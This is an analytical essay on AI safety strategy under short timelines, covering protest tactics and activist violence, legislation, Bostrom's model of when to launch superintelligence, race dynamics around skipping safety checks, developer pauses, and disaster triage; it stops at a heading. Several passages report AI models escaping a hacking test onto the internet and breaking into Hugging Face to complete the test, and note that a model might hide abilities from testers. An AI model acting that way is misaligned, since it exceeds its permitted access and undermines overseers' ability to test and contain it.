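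Attention can also help a cause when the public dislikes the protesters. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that direct action had failed. But according to Transformer, research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits the group with making insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups then won changes in policy. This is a single case, and nobody knows what those groups would have won without the roadblocks.

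Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the moderates more likely to look good by comparison. Over weeks or months, people's dislike of the radicals might instead lower their opinion of the moderates. Opponents can encourage this by treating the groups as one. The experiments also measured what people said they would support, not votes or pressure on companies. None of them concerned AI, and their results may not apply to a hunger strike, which harms only the striker.

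Despite these gaps, the evidence gives people with short timelines little reason to use extreme tactics. In the experiments, these tactics reduced support immediately, so a campaign would lose support even if timelines are short. Any benefit like the one Insulate Britain may have brought takes longer, because other groups have to turn the attention into policy.

### When a supporter turns to violence

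Stop AI's two founders were involved in PauseAI until Elmore made them leave because they wanted to break the law, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. They started Stop AI in 2024, and in February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office.

According to a statement from Stop AI, one of its founders assaulted another member in November 2025 who had refused him access to the group's money. His remarks about giving up nonviolence made the victim fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. On 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that police received a call the same day about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices, and that the company told its staff to stay inside.

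Stop AI disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and tried to warn the leading AI companies. PauseAI US condemned all threats of violence and said it had not worked with Stop AI since its founding. But Stop AI ended its statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". One reader thought this was badly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety.

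Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that the founder had said almost anything he did was justifiable, because he believed OpenAI would kill every living thing on earth. Such a belief could remove a reason for restraint, but it doesn't alone explain what he allegedly did, since most people who believe something similar never threaten anyone.

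A more serious incident followed in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In one he wrote "it's time to actually act", but PauseAI said that none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

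They still faced consequences. When Elmore landed in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, she had to answer questions about the attack. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed warnings of imminent extinction for radicalising anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed against technology, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups, and warned that ignoring their concerns could feed resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent protest gives people an alternative to violence. Two incidents are too little evidence to tell who is right.

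A movement that grows quickly should expect to face violence by one of its own supporters. If one supporter in 10,000 would turn to violence in a given year, a movement of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of an attack that year, and a movement of 10,000 has about a 63% chance. As with the unilateralist's curse, one person can act even when everyone else thinks they shouldn't.

Some precautions take little time. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. It checks placards for anything that could suggest a threat and assigns someone to keep the sidewalk clear at protests. These rules can't control a stranger on a public chat server, but if an attack happens, they let the group show that it already opposed violence.

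Protesters have continued to take more personal risks. In August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). That month the Israeli news site ynet reported that a 69-year-old woman had received 14 days in jail for helping to block OpenAI's entrance in San Francisco. The jury rejected her argument that her fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law. On 2 December a 22-year-old man reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

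Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. This gap need not mean that they are insincere or timid, because a person can be convinced that AI will soon be lethal and still expect most drastic measures to make governments less likely to stop it.

### Should a campaigner back a weak bill?

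Laws raise the same problem, because a campaigner may have to choose between a weak bill now and the hope of a strong one later. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before the US Congress in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they require:

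- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

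Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and none is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not enacted by then.

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028. On Lifland and colleagues' forecast, AI that beats top experts could well arrive by then. If it did, the law could still be useful, but it would come too late to govern how companies built the first such system. The next table gives the chance that a bill's measures start before a deadline, assuming the bill passes in six months and the deadline, if it hasn't already arrived, is equally likely to arrive in any given month.

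| Delay after the bill passes | 10 years left | 2 years left | 1 year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 6 months | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 18 months | 82% | 37% | 14% |

With an expected two years left, cutting the delay before a law takes effect from 18 months to six is worth as much as making the law 65% more effective. With ten years left, it is worth only an 11% increase. Campaigners with short timelines should therefore push hard for an early starting date, even if they have to give up some of the law's contents. Governments can set much earlier dates when they want to. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

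Whether to back a weak bill depends on how it affects the chance of passing a strong one. Suppose a weak law would do 30 units of good and could take effect in a year, while a strong law would do 100 units but would take three years and has a 50% chance of passing. If passing the weak law ruled out the strong one, holding out for the strong law would be better with an expected ten years left, by 37 units to 27. With an expected two years left, the weak law would be better, by 18 units to 11. The two choices are equally good at about 3.9 years.

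A weak law rarely makes a stronger one impossible. In this example, even a campaigner with a ten-year timeline should support the weak law unless it would cut the strong law's chance of passing from 50% to below 19%. MIRI would reject the assumption that a weak law does 30 units of good. If only a complete halt can prevent extinction, a weak law is worth almost nothing on any timeline, and a campaigner should accept one only if it makes a halt more likely.

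Some weak bills could be worse than no bill. In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte put forward a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The chance that the deadline arrives before such a ban on state laws expires is 78% if the expected time left is two years, and 26% if it is ten.

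Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* about a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. He argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. If he is right, the bill would be worse than doing nothing, and campaigners should oppose it however little time is left.

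Campaigners who rejected the June draft as too weak saw stronger proposals within six months. Their refusal may not have been the reason, since a series of incidents involving AI agents also alarmed politicians over the summer. A stronger proposal protects nobody until Congress passes it. A campaigner with a two-year AI timeline should be willing to back the revised FRONTIER Act, the least demanding of the three proposals, if it can pass and take effect sooner than the others. It leaves stronger state laws in place, and campaigners can keep asking for binding standards after it passes.

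## Should AI developers accept fewer safety checks?

Until Congress passes one of these bills, AI developers will largely decide for themselves how long to test a model before they train it further or release it. People who want them to move faster argue that during any delay, people will die of diseases that advanced AI could cure. They also argue that a careful developer achieves nothing by stopping if a careless one will soon build the same system.

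### Superintelligence as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument about lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He objects to comparing the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die before long without it.

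His simplest model offers two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

That limit depends on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence only extended the average from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The original limit also depends on there being no third choice. A patient who could have a safer operation next year might do well to wait.

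Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives the best wait in years.

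| Risk of launching now | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

Launching early makes more sense when safety research is either very slow, because waiting gains little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. When waiting is worthwhile, the best risk level at which to launch, for a given rate of progress, is the same whatever the starting risk. If the risk falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. That threshold is 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 10% if it falls by 20% a year.

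If the risk that an AI launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people alive today can expect 700 more years of life from an immediate launch and 774 from waiting nearly nine years, when the risk would still be 32%. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to 4%, but they could expect only 414 more years, because most of them would die before the launch.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

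Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. The next table applies two of his changes to the same case.

| What the decision-maker values | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Each year 3% less than the one before | 15.3 years | 23% |
| The same, but life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |

Discounting later years favours caution because it shrinks the value of living for centuries, while dying soon remains nearly as bad as before. A better life after the launch favours haste, but however good that life is, the acceptable risk in this example never rises above 52%, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

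People may also value their next few decades more than the same number of years a millennium from now. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom finds that allowing for this preference lengthens the best wait somewhat, but the adjustment he takes from health economics is mild. When the choice is between launching now and never launching, it lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

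### What a three-month check costs

Even by this standard, a short check does little harm. In the model, 0.6% of people die during a three-month delay. If the risk of launching now is 20%, a three-month check that lowers that risk by half a percentage point is worth the delay.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. In it, one person in forty dies each year, which would be 200 million out of eight billion. The actual figure is about 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. The rate will rise as people now alive grow old, so the average of 40 years can still be right. But at the actual rate, the three-month check needs to cut the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about value should still want nearly any safety test that takes weeks or months and does some good.

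In his model, the earlier the technology arrives, the longer developers should pause before launching it, because researchers have had less time to make it safe. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best launch date is 8.8 years from now. If developers could build the system today, they should hold it back for 8.8 years, and if they could build it in five years, for 3.8.

### Moving fast, then pausing

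That result assumes safety research progresses equally fast before and after the system exists. Bostrom expects it to go much faster afterwards, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, several slower years, and then very little. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some versions, it is worth speeding up earlier development to reach the productive period sooner.

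He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer that speeds up brings the danger closer straight away, but the benefit depends on a later pause that the developer or its successors may not take.

In a further version, the pause lets the developer learn how dangerous its system is. The developer considers it equally likely that the system has a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of causing catastrophe, so the expected risk is 50%. It then runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Leaving aside any safety improvements in the meantime, a pass lowers the expected risk to 20% and a failure raises it to 80%. The developer should therefore launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

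### Whose lives count, and who decides?

The paper counts only the interests of people alive now. Critics in the online discussion pointed out that its simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. A footnote in the paper allows that reading. Nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably prevent them from existing.

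Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy, not a risk he considers acceptable. He said that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. He would not defend the view that only existing people matter, but he thought its implications were worth working out as one part of a more complicated morality. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

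People can put themselves first and still care a good deal about whether humanity survives. One critic modelled people who would make the modest sacrifice of a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, their best wait before launch would be 22 years instead of about 9, which would halve the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

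Another critic objected that a patient chooses whether to have an operation, whereas in the paper a planner chooses for everyone. People may want the world to go on, or their children to grow up in one they understand, even if that shortens their own lives. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but argued that concern for their children favours a later launch and concern for their parents favours an earlier one.

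If the risk falls by 5% a year, someone who expects to live another five years would do best to launch when it is 79%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 23%. Neither preference settles who should decide. A launch affects everyone at once, whereas a surgeon can operate on one patient and not another.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, though the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström accepts that giving every person on Earth a veto would stop nearly all large technological projects, so he asks instead for democratic consent through elections in which informed voters consider the danger from AI. That would take years, so a developer with short timelines could not get such consent before it launched. This is a reason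 to delay the launch unless waiting is itself very dangerous.

### The risk of launching against the risk of waiting

In an earlier model that Bostrom cites, the goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, so the danger of waiting includes the risk that a war, pandemic or other disaster wipes everyone out in the meantime, but not ordinary deaths. Suppose that this background risk is 0.1% a year and that each year of safety research cuts the risk of launching by a tenth. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as that tenth is more than 0.1%, so humanity should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%.

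At the same rate of progress, Bostrom's model favours launching once the risk falls to 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting about 9 years instead of the other model's 38. The difference comes almost entirely from what each model counts as a loss. Someone who cites Bostrom's figures to justify skipping a test has to accept that humanity's survival matters only for the sake of people already alive.

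The survival model also shows how a threat can lead one party to launch too early. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year and be willing to launch an AI system at a 9% risk. If several governments had such systems, the most frightened would tend to launch first, and everyone else would bear the same 9% risk.

### If someone else will build it anyway

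Both models let one decision-maker choose the date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has this much control and lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It might push development into secret or military projects, or let faster chips accumulate so that progress would be more abrupt when it resumed. He thinks the least risky pause is for a leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, since the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months.

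A developer in that position may reason that if it stops to check, a more dangerous system will arrive first. Suppose its own system has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe if it skips a check and 10% if it does the check, and a rival's system has a 30% chance. Suppose also that whichever system comes first determines what happens. If k is the chance that the check lets the rival go first, the overall risk with the check is

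10% × (1 − k) + 30% × k = 10% + 20% × k

Skipping the check gives a risk of 20%, so it is better only if k is above one half. If the rival's system were three times as dangerous as the developer's own rushed one, at 60%, skipping would be better whenever k was above one fifth. If it were equally dangerous, at 20%, skipping would never be better. A developer that uses this argument therefore has to show that its rival's system would be more dangerous than its own rushed system, not just more dangerous than the system it would release after the check.

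The first system must also prevent the second from doing harm. If the rival launches its system regardless, and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 37% when the developer does its check and 44% when it doesn't. Companies now release models one after another, so their risks add up in this way. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a 2% chance of extinction would not be reason enough to halt AI development, and warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. After 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than not.

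This argument depends less on when AI will arrive than on how far behind the rival is. A developer with a six-month lead has six months for checks whether it reaches AGI in 2027 or 2040. If the rival is equally likely to catch up at any moment and the developer expects this to take six months, k stays below one half for any check shorter than about four months. So in the first example, a check that halves the developer's own risk justifies a delay of up to about four months, even if we accept the competitive argument. If the rival's system has a 60% risk, the limit is about six weeks.

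### How two careful developers end up careless

Now suppose that two developers are equally careful. Each one's system has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if the developer does the check and a 20% risk if the developer skips it, but each developer wrongly believes that the other's systems are twice as dangerous as its own. If only one developer skips the check, that developer always finishes first. If both do it or both skip it, each is equally likely to finish first. The next table shows the risk of catastrophe as one of the developers sees it.

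| | The rival checks | The rival skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| We check | 15% | 40% |
| We skip the check | 20% | 30% |

Each developer would rather run the safety checks if it could be sure that the other would too. But if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will skip them, it does better to skip them as well. When both are that suspicious, both skip the checks, even if neither is greedy or insincere, and the actual risk rises from 10% to 20%.

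The companies' history makes such distrust believable. Häggström recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. At most one developer can be right that it is safer than all the others.

Häggström compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The comparison fits if the developers distrust each other enough. If each developer in the example thought the other four times as dangerous as itself, it would skip the check even if the other didn't. If they distrust each other less, the problem is easier, because they only need a way to prove to each other that they are doing the checks. Outside auditors and public commitments can help with that.

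### What developers have done

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days to examine new models, down from months. If more of the work is now automated, a shorter period may not mean less testing, but it leaves less time to discover problems that nobody thought to test for.

That month OpenAI also updated its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out which safeguards it needs for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. An internal group advises on these decisions, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

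*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, whatever its rivals did. According to the competitive argument, a developer should not make such a promise, but making one can also reassure rivals. Dropping the commitment left Anthropic free to respond to a careless competitor, but it also gave careful competitors less reason to expect Anthropic to carry out safety checks.

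OpenAI's policy had its first serious trial that summer. In July, OpenAI models escaped onto the internet during an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

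On 18 August OpenAI went further. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both developments as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

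OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, after concluding that the model reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company had delayed parts of the work for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

During that second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called this standard "aspirational". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its frontier models without a live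 internet connection and could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release.

These reviews added checks at a time when many people's timelines were getting shorter. They also moved some checks earlier, which matters because the July break-in happened during a test. A year before, Häggström had warned that testing a model before public release requires running it inside the company, which can itself be dangerous. He also argued that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model may meet in use, and that a clever model might hide its abilities from testers. If he is right, developers can't make a model safe just by adding tests, and also need containment that holds if the tests miss something.

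### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

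They include Nate Soares, who wants a halt to AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known as Beff Jezos for wanting it to go faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is also too short to answer the competitive argument. A company can believe, without contradicting itself, that a technology is dangerous and that it is safer to build it first.

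But Anthropic would need to show that its own rushed system is safer than a rival's, and that building it first would prevent the rival's from doing harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of catastrophe at between 10% and 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites. With a risk that high, skipping a short check that removes much of it would not be justified even if the rival's system were twice as dangerous.

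### Do the pauses show that checks are affordable?

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If a rival is equally likely to overtake at any moment, a complete stop of that length gives it a 3% chance of overtaking during the stop when the expected time to overtake is two years, and a 13% chance when it is six months. Both figures are well below the 50% chance that would justify skipping the check in the first competitive example. They also overstate the chance in OpenAI's case, because much of its work continued during the August pause.

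OpenAI could therefore accept these pauses on almost any timeline, and it released Astra within weeks of the first one. This is good evidence that a leading developer can stop for two weeks. It is weak evidence about a six-month pause, or about a smaller company with no lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself has said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground.

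An affordable pause may still be too short. Only a month after OpenAI announced its first pause and the overhaul of its research systems, another of its models reached the internet. A pause of fixed length ends whether or not the problem is solved, so a developer should decide beforehand what evidence would justify restarting, and resume only once it has that evidence.

Developers could take longer pauses with less disadvantage if they paused together. In September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with OpenAI's rivals, though Siddiqui noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement might be difficult. The companies have so far paused at different times, OpenAI in August and September and Anthropic from December. If they had paused in the same weeks, neither would have lost ground to the other.

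## What do medicine and public health skip in an emergency, and what do they keep?

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when the danger justified a pause. Doctors also have to act before they know enough, but emergency medicine has rules about which steps they may skip and who may approve skipping them, as well as records of what happened to the patients.

### Triage in a minute

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. START (simple triage and rapid treatment) is a widely used method for disasters with more casualties than rescuers can treat at once. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983. The rescuer makes four checks in a fixed order:

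1. Can the person walk? Anyone who can goes to a separate area and gets a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. Is the person breathing? If not, the rescuer opens the airway. Someone who still doesn't breathe gets a black tag, for dead or beyond help. Someone who starts breathing, or who is taking more than 30 breaths a minute, gets a red tag, for immediate treatment.
3. Is blood reaching the hands? A person with no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingertip takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after a squeeze, gets a red tag.
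4. Can the person follow a simple instruction? Anyone who can't gets a red tag, and everyone left gets a yellow one, meaning that treatment can wait.

Triage checks take less than a minute and look for conditions that could kill within an hour, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues, 2022). A check uses about a sixtieth of the time a casualty may have left, so it is worth doing even in a disaster. The rescuer skips the medical history, scans and diagnosis, but still checks every casualty.

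*METASTART* (2021) combined 32 studies of START and found that rescuers put 73% of casualties in the right category, rated 14% as too urgent and rated 10% as not urgent enough. It concluded that the method is not accurate enough to rely on, though other methods may be no better. When researchers applied three triage systems to data on 208 victims of the 2005 London bombings, the top category included only half of the critically injured.

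Rescuers do worse without a triage method, at least on written cases. In a trial that Wisnesky and colleagues review, Badiali and colleagues gave some of 400 non-professional rescuers last-minute training in START. The trained group sorted 94% of cases correctly and the untrained group 60%. The untrained group's errors would have caused 458 preventable deaths in 6,000 cases, compared with 91 in the trained group. Real casualties are harder to judge than written ones, but the trial suggests that even a few minutes of training can prevent many errors.

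### Two kinds of error

American guidance lets ambulance crews overrate injuries far more often than underrate them when deciding who should go to a specialised trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets a target of missing at most 5% of seriously injured patients (undertriage), but accepts sending up to 35% of those with lesser injuries (overtriage).

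If 100 people in every 1,000 are seriously injured, a crew that just meets both targets takes 95 of them to the trauma centre and misses five. It also takes 315 people who don't need to be there, about three quarters of all arrivals.

The two limits differ because a missed patient may die, while an unnecessary trip mostly wastes money and staff time. A study that Newgard and colleagues cite found that seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. If missing a serious injury is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, crews should send anyone with more than a 5% chance of serious injury to one of these centres.

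Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real cases, and vice versa. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examined three years of alarms at a Swiss trauma centre. One rule raised the alarm for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident. The paper calculated that dropping this rule would have prevented 257 false alarms but missed another eight seriously injured patients. The hospital should keep the rule if missing one such patient is worse than about 32 false alarms.

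In practice, ambulance crews miss the stricter target. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found undertriage of 14% to 34% and overtriage of 12% to 31%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that no comprehensive trauma system keeps undertriage within the recommended limits without too much overtriage. Quick triage decisions still go wrong, but researchers know roughly how often they err in each direction.

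### When false alarms cost lives

Newgard and colleagues' guideline does not cover disasters, when a patient who doesn't need urgent care may take a bed or a surgeon from somebody who is dying. In *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, Frykberg (2002) looked for this effect in ten bombings or groups of bombings. He measured overtriage as the share of people sent for urgent care who were not critically injured, so his percentages aren't comparable with the 35% limit.

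| Bombing | Overtriage | Later deaths among critically injured survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford, 1974 | 8% | 0 of 22 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 20% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 37% | 5 of 52 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 47% | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 56% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 57% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 74% | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 75% | 1 of 3 (33%) |
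| Old Bailey, London, 1973 | 79% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 80% | 7 of 19 (37%) |

The correlation between the two rates was 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Frykberg attributes this to people with minor injuries reaching the hospital first and in large numbers, so that staff take longer to find the few who need surgery at once.

Several of the death rates are based on only a few patients, but the pattern remains when the bombings are grouped. Among critically injured survivors, 6% died where overtriage was below 50%, compared with 27% where it was above 50%. Frykberg notes that Beirut and Cu Chi were far from large hospitals, so rescuers had to evacuate everybody and treatment came late. Without those two bombings, the 27% falls only to 24%. *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut* (Frykberg and Tepas, 1988) had already reported the same relationship.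 Eight of the ten bombings took place before that paper, so the later analysis hardly confirms it independently.

False alarms may not have caused the deaths. In the simulation in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong, 2007), more overtriage could go with more deaths, fewer deaths or a mixture. For example, if fewer of the casualties are critically injured, a larger share of the alarms is false, but each critical patient also gets more attention. In every version, the number of critical patients relative to the available treatment teams mattered more than overtriage did.

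In both accounts, false alarms do more harm when capacity is short. If missing a seriously injured patient is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the hospital, sending someone is justified once their chance of serious injury reaches 5%. If the hospital is full and each unnecessary trip does five times as much harm, while missing a patient is as bad as before, that threshold rises to 21%. AI safety also has few people who can investigate urgent problems. A funder that marks every application as urgent, or a campaigner who calls every new model an emergency, can delay work on the cases that are urgent.

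### Who may lower the standard of care?

The Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009) set out what American states should do when a disaster leaves hospitals unable to give every patient normal care. Under its "crisis standards of care", the state government formally declares that this has happened, which gives medical staff legal protection while they ration what they have.

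Hospitals first use their normal capacity, then stretch it in ways that should have little effect on patients, and only then move to crisis care. Before they formally ration a resource such as ventilators, they must meet these conditions or be in the process of meeting them:

- They have identified exactly what is in critically short supply.
- They have used all their spare capacity and tried to conserve, reuse, adapt and substitute supplies.
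- They have asked health officials for more, and regional, state and federal supplies are not enough.
- They cannot move patients elsewhere or bring in supplies in time.
- The state has declared an emergency.

In an emergency, a state may let staff do work outside their usual licences, and hospitals may treat people in unusual places. Doctors may give a ventilator to the patient most likely to benefit, even if another patient dies as a result. But the Institute of Medicine insists that professional ethics stay the same. Staff still owe each patient the best care they can reasonably give, remain accountable for their decisions, and should relieve the pain of patients they cannot save.

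Before dropping a safety test for lack of time, an AI developer that followed this procedure would have to show that it had moved staff from other work, automated what it could and asked outsiders for help.

In Idaho, this procedure took about a day. By September 2021, COVID-19 patients had overwhelmed the state's hospitals, and a large hospital group asked the state to declare crisis standards. Although people were dying, the state still got a second opinion before acting. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare reports that an advisory committee met on 15 September, checked that hospitals had exhausted their other options and recommended a statewide declaration. The department's director issued it the next day. Hospitals that could still provide normal care were free to do so.

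The crisis standards were also meant to last only until hospitals had enough resources to treat everyone normally. Idaho lifted them everywhere except the north on 22 November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Idaho ends crisis standards of care for most of the state*. Patient numbers were still high, but most hospitals could cope with them again.

When to declare a crisis is still a matter of judgement. The Institute of Medicine found no evidence that any measure, such as the number of free beds, predicts when a hospital will need crisis standards. It still advised officials to prepare for a shortage before they had firm proof of one.

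The committee wrote this guidance in a hurry, during the 2009 influenza pandemic. It held one four-day meeting and acknowledged that the lack of time had limited the evidence and the people it could consult. It published its advice anyway and planned a second phase with more public consultation. That phase produced the Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2012), which kept the original definition and the five main elements. Publishing early worked well here because the committee said what it had skipped and later did it.

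### Hydroxychloroquine and the RECOVERY trial

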